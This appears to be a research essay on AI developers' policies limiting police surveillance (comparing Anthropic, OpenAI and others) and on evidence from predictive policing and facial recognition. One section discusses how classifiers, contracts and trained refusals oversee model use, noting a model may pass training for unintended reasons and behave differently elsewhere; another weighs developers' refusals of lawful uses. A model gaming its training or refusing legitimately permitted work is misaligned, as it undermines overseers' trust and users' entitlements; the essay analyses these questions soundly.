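| Whom it binds | Everyone who uses Claude, unless a government contract changes the terms | The Department of War | OpenAI, when it chooses government work | OpenAI and, through training, its models |
| Surveillance it forbids | Tracking people without their consent, live or from stored data | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, and intentional domestic surveillance of them | Unauthorised or unconstrained monitoring, and retaliation against people for using their rights | "Persecution or mass surveillance" |
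| Police decisions | The model may not make or suggest them | Domestic law enforcement only where the law lets the military take part | The model may inform them, but people must make them | The red lines do not mention them |
| What it permits | Legal research, anonymised analysis, and tracking that people have agreed to | "All lawful purposes", within the limits above | Investigations and intelligence operations, within the limits above | Whatever users ask, unless a higher rule forbids it |
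| What it leaves undefined | When a government customer's safeguards are "adequate" | "Surveillance", "tracking" and "intentionally" | Who must authorise monitoring, and how many people make it "mass" | "Mass surveillance" |
| The protest list | Forbidden | Probably forbidden for US persons | Forbidden if unauthorised or meant as retaliation | Forbidden if it counts as mass surveillance or exposes private information |

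Anthropic's standard policy is the strictest. It forbids facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations. It also covers data that someone has already collected, so an analyst can't get round it by waiting until the march is over. A programmer may not use Claude to build or improve the surveillance software the analyst would run. The police could still use Claude to count, from anonymised data, how many people crossed the square between two and four o'clock, but not to identify them.

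A rule this broad also blocks searches that almost everyone would want. A detective looking for an abducted child could not use Claude to trace the kidnapper's car, since the kidnapper has not consented. A clause in the policy lets Anthropic agree different limits with "certain governmental customers" to suit their mission and legal powers, if it judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. The policy gives no criteria for that judgement and doesn't name the customers, so residents can't tell from it what their police may use Claude for.

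These exceptions have grown. In 2024 Anthropic let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, but kept its bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for the Department also allowed offensive cyber operations.

An exception could also leave a suspect with less protection than a job applicant. Anthropic's customers must tell people when a decision about their job or housing was based on a recommendation from Claude. This duty does not extend to police decisions, because the standard policy bans Claude from those. If a contract lifted the ban, the police would not have to tell anyone unless the contract also required it.

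OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" with some exceptions. It binds a military department, which the Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps out of police work, but a city's police could sign similar terms. If they did, the contract language from March would probably rule out the protest list, because the analyst wants to use location records from a broker and that language prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons, even with data the agency has bought. A foreign student at the protest might still be unprotected, because "U.S. persons" usually means citizens and permanent residents. The July principles cover everyone within the government's jurisdiction.

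Those principles come closest to covering the protest list. Besides retaliation, they rule out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. A list of marchers reveals their politics, so the police would violate them if they used the list to decide whom to stop. But the analyst might say he only wants to prepare for the next march, and neither OpenAI nor the model can determine what officers will do with the list a month later.

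The Model Spec's red line on mass surveillance appears in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. In the October 2025 version, the instructions that nobody can override mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. They would not help much in a city where no law forbids the list. Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 version puts more emphasis on private personal information and tells the model not to get round a prohibition by delegating the task. The rule on delegation matters when several AI agents work together, because one could collect the phone records, another match them to names and a third do the ranking.

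The new version may also have the opposite effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has reorganised the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The analyst's intent is clear, so the marchers have to rely on the model giving enough weight to minimising harm, another of the five values.

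### Terms for ordinary customers

Most police forces will never negotiate their own contract with OpenAI, so its general usage policies matter more to them. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that forbids predicting whether a person will offend "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". The wording is close to that of the EU's AI Act, and "solely" makes it just as easy to evade. The policy also forbids classifying people by their social behaviour, which might cover the analyst's ranking.

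OpenAI's policy on live biometric identification in public places is stricter than the EU AI Act. The policy bans the practice for all customers, while the Act has exceptions for missing people, imminent threats and certain suspects, according to OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* required the company's approval for national security or intelligence purposes, but that clause did not mention the police.

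The terms may also depend on who sells the model. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and in May 2024 it clarified that US police departments may not use them there for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which would rule out the protest list. In early 2025, the acceptable use policy of xAI, which develops the Grok models, was vaguer. It told users not to violate a person's privacy, and the analyst could reply that people marching down a public street have little privacy there.

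### "Mass", "unconstrained" and "intentionally"

"Mass" surveillance could mean watching many people, watching a large share of the population, or watching people whom nobody suspects of anything. The protest list covers several thousand marchers, which is a large number but less than 1 per cent of residents in a city of a million. Since nobody suspects the marchers, the list is mass surveillance in the first and third senses but perhaps not in the second. The third sense would also cover a murder detective's request to identify every phone near the scene.

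OpenAI's July principles describe mass domestic surveillance by its methods and purposes, not by how many people it targets, so retaliating against a single journalist would seem to count. That is worth banning, but "mass" is a poor label for it, and an agency's lawyers could argue that the ban can't apply to surveillance of one person.

Almost any limit could take a search outside a ban on "unconstrained" monitoring. If the analyst had to type in a reason and delete the list after five years, his force could call the search constrained. The February contract makes this argument easier because it bans unconstrained monitoring "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the statutes, executive order and directives listed just before. Those authorities already constrain the Department, at least on paper. The ban would protect people better if the contract specified the constraints a search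 needs, such as a named suspect or a judge's approval.

"Intentionally" excludes accidents, but it may also exclude results that everyone can foresee. Intelligence agencies distinguish collecting data on their targets from collecting other people's data along the way, which they call incidental collection. According to The Intercept, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2013 that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents that Snowden leaked a few months later showed that it routinely collected vast quantities of such data.

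An analyst who requests the protest list plainly intends to identify the protesters. But an analyst who could not request it might instead ask for everyone who was near a particular wanted man on Saturday afternoon. If the man was on the march, the answer would include much of the crowd, and the analyst could say that he was only looking for one person.

Agencies need some allowance for collecting information about people they are not targeting. An agency that reads a foreign spy's messages will sometimes read an American's reply, and it could not work under a contract that treated every such reply as a breach. A more protective clause would specify what happens to this information, for example by requiring the analyst to delete information about everyone except the target within a week. The published parts of OpenAI's contract leave this to existing law.

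The meaning of "surveillance" is also open to dispute. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would apply the word to using federal and commercial databases to compile dossiers on private citizens. He is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the published clauses contain no definition that would prove him wrong.

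### The law as it stood at signing

If a contract allows "all lawful purposes", a government might expand the permitted uses by changing the law. OpenAI responds that its contract refers to the surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Department must keep to those standards even if they are later relaxed. This would matter most for Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence gathering, and for the Pentagon's own directives, because the executive branch can rewrite both without Congress. The Department would still have to follow any stricter rules adopted later. *Chatrie*, for example, came four months after the contract and requires a warrant regardless of the contract's terms.

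The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It gives a date for one policy, a January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. It also names the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law", which lawyers would normally take to mean the law in force when the Department acts.

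An unpublished clause may settle the matter. But freezing the text of a law would not stop officials from secretly changing how the government interprets it.

Freezing the law also keeps its gaps. When someone asked on X whether the contract let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept calls this false. A declassified government report from 2022 describes such collection, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data with its lawyers' approval. The March language on purchased data is more valuable than a promise to follow existing law because it forbids something the Department's lawyers thought was legal.

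### Who can check each kind of limit

A developer can limit how an agency uses its model through a contract, software that detects forbidden uses, or training that makes the model refuse them. OpenAI says its agreement with the Department combines contract terms with software safeguards and safety-trained models.

A supplier can enforce the limits in a contract only if it knows what the agency is doing. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, so it could not have known whether the Department was keeping to the two restrictions. OpenAI can end its contract if the Department breaks the terms, but it would have to find out first. It plans to involve security-cleared engineers and safety researchers in the work, although The Intercept questions how a few experts could oversee an organisation with more than two million service members.

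Outsiders can't read the full contract. OpenAI reports that the Department "affirmed" that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would not use the models without a new agreement. Carson doubts that the contract contains this commitment, and Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could settle such doubts only by releasing the contract. The people under surveillance are not parties to it, so they would usually struggle to sue over a breach even if they discovered one.

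A classifier is a separate program that reads a model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks the forbidden ones. OpenAI can run and update classifiers because the Department uses its models in the cloud. The company says this lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic monitors its ordinary customers too. It can warn them, slow their access or cut them off, and some of its filters block answers immediately.

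The developer can measure how many forbidden requests a classifier catches in tests, but the agency may learn what the classifier blocks only when it blocks something. An update could change what is blocked overnight, which is close to what the Department feared from Anthropic. The monitoring may also expose confidential police queries to the supplier, including the names of informants and victims. Even with access to these queries, the classifier may be unable to detect the purpose of a search, since police could make the same request for every phone in a square at three o'clock to find a bomber or to list marchers.

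A trained refusal stays with the model, even on servers that the developer can't reach. It is also the easiest limit for outsiders to test, because anyone with access to a model can ask it for a protest list and see what it does. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of OpenAI tests for how well the company's models follow its Model Spec. An agency can also run its own tests before it installs a new version.

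However, the public can test only the models it can use. A company may give an agency a different version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, so a refusal by the public model is weak evidence that the agency's model would also refuse. The training can also fail. OpenAI acknowledges that no training process covers every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

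An independent inspector could check all three if the law gave inspectors the full contract, the classifier's logs and access to the version the police use. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI offers public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. The company also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind a government decision. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, but they might come to depend on the company whose models they are inspecting. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI to its aim of making the tools work with other developers' models where feasible.

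### Companies nobody elected

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" applies to all these limits, and OpenAI accepts much of it. In its July principles, OpenAI calls itself "not elected" and says that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". It has also warned that training models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality". Yet it keeps a list of government uses it won't support, and its own staff decide what each item covers.

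OpenAI compares this process to the common law, in which each decision guides later ones. But courts normally publish their judgments, so people can criticise them and predict the next one. OpenAI commits to sharing its precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, and does not commit to publishing them. A police force that OpenAI turned down might never learn that OpenAI had approved the same request from another force.

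The usual reply is that refusing to help with something is different from forbidding it. A printer who turns down a leaflet hasn't banned it, because the customer can go to another printer. Similarly, an agency can build its own tool or buy a different model. Even Thayer, who took the Department's side against Anthropic, accepts that a company may turn down the government's business.

The strength of this reply depends on what other suppliers offer. OpenAI believes that several other leading developers generally share its red lines. If they all enforced the same limits and no other model was good enough, their refusals would amount to a ban that no legislature had passed. If one capable supplier accepted any lawful use, the limits might do little except change who got the contract. Developers' limits therefore protect people most when the companies have the most power over public policy,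 so their defenders can't claim that the limits are both effective and no constraint on the government.

The Department had a deal with OpenAI within hours of dropping Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave it without a model. But the new contract also limited surveillance, and OpenAI strengthened those limits within days, after widespread criticism. Public pressure on a company produced limits that Congress had not. However, The Intercept cites a CNBC report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract.

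Developers could answer much of the objection by treating their limits as provisional, publishing each one with the reason for it and withdrawing it once a legislature had settled the question. OpenAI supports legislation on domestic surveillance and thinks companies should inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Virginia's legislators already allow police to use number-plate readers to look for missing people. A developer that blocked those searches would be overruling the legislators, unless it could show that its model did the job badly.

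There would have to be exceptions for laws such as Hungary's, which lets police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. A developer that refused to help would be defying an elected parliament. It would have to justify its refusal by the marchers' rights, since it could not argue that the law had not yet addressed the technology.

In the American city with no surveillance law, a model that refuses to produce the protest list does not overrule any decision by voters or their representatives. The police could still compile the list by hand, but they would need the roomful of analysts that the model was meant to replace.

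## Does the agency's measure of success match public safety? Evidence from predictive policing

People who want police AI to follow something other than the agency often suspect that the agency's measure of success doesn't match public safety. Predictive policing is a good test because forces have used it for more than a decade and researchers have measured some of the results. To use the software, a force has to turn its goal into a number, usually recorded crimes or arrests. A system that follows the agency will mostly serve the public too if that number tracks how safe people are, but otherwise it can do what the force asked and leave residents no safer.

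### Crime and recorded crime

Police records include only crimes that somebody reports or an officer finds. American victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022, according to official figures in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). A 2012 government report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes to the police than white and higher-income victims. Records can therefore exaggerate a poor district's share of burglaries even if every officer is fair.

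The crimes that officers find depend on where they go and what they look for. Burglary victims can call the police wherever they live, but police usually record cannabis possession only if an officer searches the person carrying it. If a force doubles its patrols in one district, recorded drug offences there may double while drug use stays the same. A rise in arrests could therefore mean more crime or just more officers, and a fall in reported burglaries could mean that residents have given up reporting them.

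Software trained on these records learns both where people offend and where police look. Lum and Isaac (2016) write in *To predict and serve?* that it is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac measured the gap for drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a simulated population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey from 2011. By this estimate, the rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But in the police records for 2010, two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

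They then fed the city's drug crime records into an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American suppliers of predictive policing software. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks. It divides a city into squares and estimates the rate of crime in each square at time t as:

rate(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual crime rate. Each past crime, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises that rate, where θ sets the size of the increase and ω sets how fast it fades. The formula does not include race, and PredPol said this omission "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" (The Markup, 2021). But the formula does not include patrols either, so it does not distinguish a dangerous street from one where police record more crime because they watch it closely.

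For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm would have sent police to. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second simulation, they assumed officers found 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Once those extra crimes went into the records, the algorithm predicted a growing gap in crime between the targeted squares and the rest.

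Critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home, where the health survey would place them. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drugs were a test case because an independent survey existed, and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The second simulation also doesn't depend on where people take drugs.

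The objection about drugs still limits the finding. Police have more discretion over drug offences than over almost any other crime, so burglary records are probably much less skewed. The simulation shows what would happen if a force gave the software drug records, not how any force actually used the software.

### When patrols follow the records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al.) explains mathematically why the software can fail to correct its errors. Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, with equal crime. Its records contain 60 crimes from A and 40 from B, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in A. Each day the force sends its only patrol to a district chosen at random in proportion to the records, so on the first day A gets the patrol with probability 0.6. The patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district. The force records every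 crime the patrol finds and no others.

The next recorded crime comes from A with probability 0.6, which gives A 61 of the 101 records. Otherwise it comes from B, and A has 60 of the 101. A's expected share is therefore:

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.60

The same calculation applies after every new record, so the expected split stays at 60/40 however long the force runs the system, although the correct split is 50/50. Sixty per cent of the crime officers find is in A only because they spend 60 per cent of their time there, so more data does not fix the error.

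An individual city can drift away from the average. Its long-run split is drawn at random from a beta distribution that here depends only on the starting records. If a city starts with 60 records for A and 40 for B, A's share usually ends up within ten percentage points of 60 per cent. If it starts with 6 and 4, early chance events have a much larger effect, and B would end up with most of the patrols in about a quarter of such cities.

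Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10 per cent of its visits to A and 11 per cent of its visits to B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend about 52 per cent of their time in B. But Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols eventually climbs to 100 per cent, even if A starts with more records. At the 60/40 split, A produces an average of 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 new records a day and B produces 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044. B therefore supplies 42 per cent of new records, slightly more than its 40 per cent of the old ones. This raises B's share of all records, which brings it more patrols, and the cycle continues until B receives all of them.

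With such similar districts, A and B would draw level only after about 7,000 records on average, and B would not reach 90 per cent until the city had trillions. Bigger differences in crime speed this up, as does software that discards old records. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with the two Oakland districts that had the most recorded drug crime. One district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it ended up with all of them.

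Residents report crime regardless of where police patrol, so their reports weaken the feedback loop. When reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 56.7 per cent. The error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate. The runaway loop describes drug enforcement better than burglary patrols, because residents report burglaries more often than drug offences.

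The paper also offers a repair, which is to discount the crimes that patrols find according to how often patrols visit. In the example with equal crime, the force would keep 40 per cent of the records from A, chosen at random, and 60 per cent of those from B. If r is the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the average number of new records per day becomes:

A: 0.6 × r × 0.4 = 0.24r

B: 0.4 × r × 0.6 = 0.24r

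The districts now add records at the same rate, so the split moves towards 50/50. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, new records arrive in the correct ratio of 10 to 11. Reported crimes don't need this discount because they don't depend on patrols.

Discounting works only if the force knows where its officers have been. The Markup asked 38 American police departments for that information, and only one supplied enough to analyse. Discounting also can't correct for officers who search people in A for behaviour they would ignore in B. The goal of matching patrols to the amount of crime is also a value choice, since a simple count of crimes gives a stolen bicycle the same weight as a stabbing.

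Feedback also affects older methods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recent crimes cluster, in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was fairer and more accurate in the short term, but its bias grew faster, and in some cases it sent too many patrols to white neighbourhoods. A city that drops the software and returns to hot-spot policing may therefore keep the problem, and it can't use the Oakland results to predict which residents will be harmed.

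### The Los Angeles field trial

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested whether real patrols prevent crime, which simulations can't show. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department over 510 test days between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, on separate maps, the algorithm and a crime analyst marked the 150-by-150-metre boxes where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. A random draw decided which map the officers received, and the officers did not know there were two kinds.

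The algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts did. In one division, its boxes contained 4.7 per cent of the targeted crimes on days when officers were using the other map, compared with 2.1 per cent for the analyst's boxes and about 1 per cent for boxes placed at random. It was also more accurate than an analyst in two districts of Kent, England, where officers saw neither map.

The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. For every 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the algorithm's boxes, a division had about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58, or 7.4 per cent. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant.

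That 7.4 per cent compares patrols in the algorithm's boxes with no patrols in them, not with patrols that followed an analyst. The gap between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) concedes that the data can't show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did, although its introduction credits the algorithm with doubling the crime prevented. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to which programmes work, wrongly presents the 7.4 per cent as a significant improvement over the analysts' maps.

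Even the comparison with no patrols is uncertain, because the random draw determined which map officers used but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there between emergency calls, so they may have had less time to go on days with a lot of crime. In that case, the link between more patrol time and less crime would partly reflect crime's effect on patrols.

Comparing total crime on the two kinds of day avoids this problem. The Foothill division used each kind of map for 62 days and recorded 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on the algorithm's days and 8.9 on the analyst's. These numbers are compatible with a small benefit from the algorithm or with none.

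Several of the seven researchers behind the 2015 paper had a stake in the product. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded PredPol, three others sat on its advisory board, and the remaining two worked for the police forces involved. The paper discloses the links to PredPol and reports the standard errors that reveal the study's main weakness. But a department considering a purchase should give more weight to independent trials. The research organisation RAND ran one in Shreveport, Louisiana, using a model the police had built themselves, and found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

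### Who the Los Angeles police arrested

Brantingham and colleagues later used data from the Los Angeles trial to test whether the algorithm had changed whom the police arrested. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. There were about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime than the analysts' boxes, and arrests per crime were no higher.

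This is good evidence that forecasting software does not always make arrests more racially skewed. It does not show that the arrests were fair, because an algorithm that was as biased as a human analyst would also pass the test. The study also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The Los Angeles police had about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year and made arrests in only 1.6 per cent of them, so the data leave out most of the encounters that residents might resent.

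The study also tested the software under favourable conditions. The algorithm used only burglary and vehicle crime, which victims mostly report themselves, so any feedback would have led police towards places where people were calling for help. Brantingham and colleagues think "pessimism may be warranted" if a force adds arrests, personal information or crimes that depend on police discretion. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the Oakland simulation, which used drug records.

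### Chicago's list of people

Chicago tried to predict who would be involved in gun violence. Its Strategic Subjects List began as a small pilot. In 2013 the police gave local commanders the names of 426 people an algorithm rated most at risk, so that the commanders could intervene. One person on the list was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record. A police commander visited him at home to warn him not to commit any more crimes.

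RAND researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and also examined homicides across the city. The list did not reduce gun violence. The people on it were no less likely to be shot than the comparison group, but they were more likely to be arrested.

This is the clearest case of an agency's measure of success failing to match public safety. A force that counted arrests would have recorded a success, even though the people it had identified as in danger were no safer. The comparison was not randomised, so the people on the list may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see. The result also depended on what commanders did with the names as much as on the algorithm that picked them.

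Focused deterrence, another approach aimed at high-risk people, has had better results. Police combine a warning with social services and community support. R Street Institute, an American think tank, cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence. Chicago instead expanded the list. By 2016 more than 280,000 residents had scores high enough for the police to take an interest. The city ended the programme in 2019 after its inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable and found that the police had attached consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction.

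### A forecast nobody followed

In 2023, The Markup compared forecasts that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Plainfield was an unusually good place to test accuracy because its police had bought the software but said they never used it to direct patrols. Patrols prompted by the forecasts therefore could not have deterred the predicted crimes and made accurate forecasts look wrong.

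Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts matched a reported crime in type, place and shift, a success rate of less than half a per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and serious assaults, and 0.1 per cent for burglaries.

These figures are low partly because there were few crimes to predict. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types. If each crime had matched just one forecast, even perfect software making that many forecasts would have scored about 1.4 per cent. The software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 per cent, which is a higher share than in the Los Angeles trial, although the boxes, crimes and cities were different.

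The low success rate still matters to people who live in a marked box. By the rule for setting thresholds, acting on a one-in-200 chance makes sense only if a missed crime is about 200 times as bad as a needless visit. That may be true if an officer drives past, but it is much harder to defend if the officer stops and searches whoever is on the pavement.

Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year, and a police captain told The Markup that the money might have been better spent on the department's youth mentoring programme. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, said their own experience already led them to similar predictions. None of the other 37 departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. This is only weak evidence against the software, because a patrol that deters a burglar produces no arrest.

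### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Most of these products are gone. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime, and Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and software for managing patrols, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers. R Street Institute finds that American police forces now rarely buy forecasting on its own. Suppliers build it into larger systems marketed as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence", which makes the forecasting harder to test separately.

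Federal Border Patrol agents have begun using predictions to choose which drivers to stop. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) found that the agency was monitoring millions of drivers across the United States. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units also analyse financial data and have local police pull over people nobody suspects of a particular crime. The Montana Highway Patrol stopped one such person, Kyle Olson. The agency says its units use "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*.

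A count of successful searches would be weak evidence that the programme works, because agents who stop enough drivers will find some smugglers by chance. To judge the programme, outsiders would need to know how often agents stopped a driver and found nothing, and how often police find contraband when they stop similar drivers at random.

British forces are still adopting predictive tools. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a model that West Midlands Police use to predict knife crime, and notes that there is little research on the accuracy of predictive crime maps. Hutchinson's *Fighting crime with code* (2026) reports that Bedfordshire Police are using AI to try to stop crime before it happens. The civil liberties group Liberty wants independent testing before any force uses such a system on the public, and continuous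 monitoring afterwards (*Demand Limits on Police AI*).

Good evidence on place-based forecasting is scarce. The R Street Institute describes a 2024 review that screened 161 studies. Only six met the review's strongest standard, which required a randomised field test that also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere.

The most promising results come from risk terrain modelling, which maps features that tend to attract crime, such as vacant buildings and off-licences. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many serious assaults took place in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the findings to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Evaluations in several cities found that acting on such maps reduced crime, but a force that judged itself by arrests might never consider measures such as building houses.

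### How each target fares

The agency's wishes are a reasonable target when the force measures something it can't easily influence, such as burglaries that victims report, but a poor one when it counts arrests or drug seizures, which rise with police activity. Several forces stopped using software that wasn't helping them, which supports the view that agencies can correct their own mistakes. But Chicago took years to stop, and by then its police had scored hundreds of thousands of people.

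The law, including the EU's AI Act, restricts predictions about people more than predictions about places. From 2011 the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to pick out likely offenders, including children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said the aim was to make the targets move away or sue. Some did sue, and in 2024 the office agreed to pay four residents $105,000, admitted it had violated constitutional rights and permanently ended the programme. A law-following system might have refused from the start to help arrange those visits, but it would have had no obvious reason to refuse to produce Plainfield's forecasts, because inaccurate software is usually legal.

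Residents can't sensibly vote on predictive policing software without knowing how often it is right, and police and suppliers have often withheld the information needed for public control. In 2020 Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. In Los Angeles, however, basic facts about the programmes came out only after years of litigation over public records. The Markup could study Geolitica's forecasts for 38 places only because someone had left them on an unsecured server.

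For the people under surveillance, the main gap in the evidence is how much harm a wrong forecast does. David Weisburd, a criminologist who reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that sending officers to a place can itself do harm. In one study, Black and Latino boys whom police had stopped were more distressed afterwards and went on to break more rules. If stops have this effect, needless ones may cause some of the crime that the software then predicts. But residents of heavily policed areas also suffer many of the burglaries, so protecting them can't simply mean sending fewer officers.

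Developers can set limits themselves, as PredPol did when it left out race, personal details and drug crime. This probably helped, since drug records produced the worst results in the simulations. But the company had little reason to publicise how rarely its forecasts came true, and its founders ran the trial that its supporters relied on most.

### The trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would have to measure safety independently of the police. Each week, researchers with no stake in the software could randomly assign each district of a city to use the software's map, an analyst's map or no map. They would also set patrol time, so that busy days could not distort the results. They would compare recorded crime and arrests with hospital records of assaults and a survey asking residents whether they had been victims. Officers would log every stop, including those in which they found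 nothing.

The trial would need to be much bigger than the one in Los Angeles. If the software prevents twice as much crime as an analyst, as the 2015 estimates suggest, researchers would need roughly 6,800 test days to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could collect that many in about 11 months by running the trial in all 21 Los Angeles divisions. A study that also compared assaults or survey answers might take longer, because assaults are rarer than thefts and surveys are less precise.

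If recorded crime, hospital admissions and the crime residents say they experience all fell together, the force's measure would be a fair guide to public safety, and the case for letting the software follow the agency would be much stronger. If arrests rose but hospital admissions didn't fall, the force would be pursuing the wrong goal, however accurate its software was.

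## Do legal rules and human review protect people? Evidence from police facial recognition

When police search for a face, they usually want what the public wants, which is to find a particular person. The main danger is that the software identifies the wrong person. People who would let police AI follow the agency or the law answer that the software only makes suggestions, and an officer checks them before arresting anyone. Many American forces have made this a written rule, and a growing number of court cases describe what happened when officers broke it.

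### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, was looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Facial recognition software matched the man to Alain Vizcay Osorio. Kilmer got a warrant, and Osorio went to jail. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 2024 or January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank when the man presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

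Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, the Florence department's policy is that a face match is only a lead and can't establish a suspect's identity on its own. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. That is the test for qualified immunity, which shields American officials from damages unless the right they violated was already clear.

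In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith of the Eastern District of Kentucky let the case go ahead. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that qualified immunity did not protect Kilmer at this stage. He also saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have got his warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

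Kilmer could still win, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. A trial court's ruling also doesn't bind other judges. But Meredith's remark about the warrant applies beyond this case. An arrest warrant is supposed to add a second human check, by someone outside the police, but a judge can't question a face match that the application doesn't properly explain.

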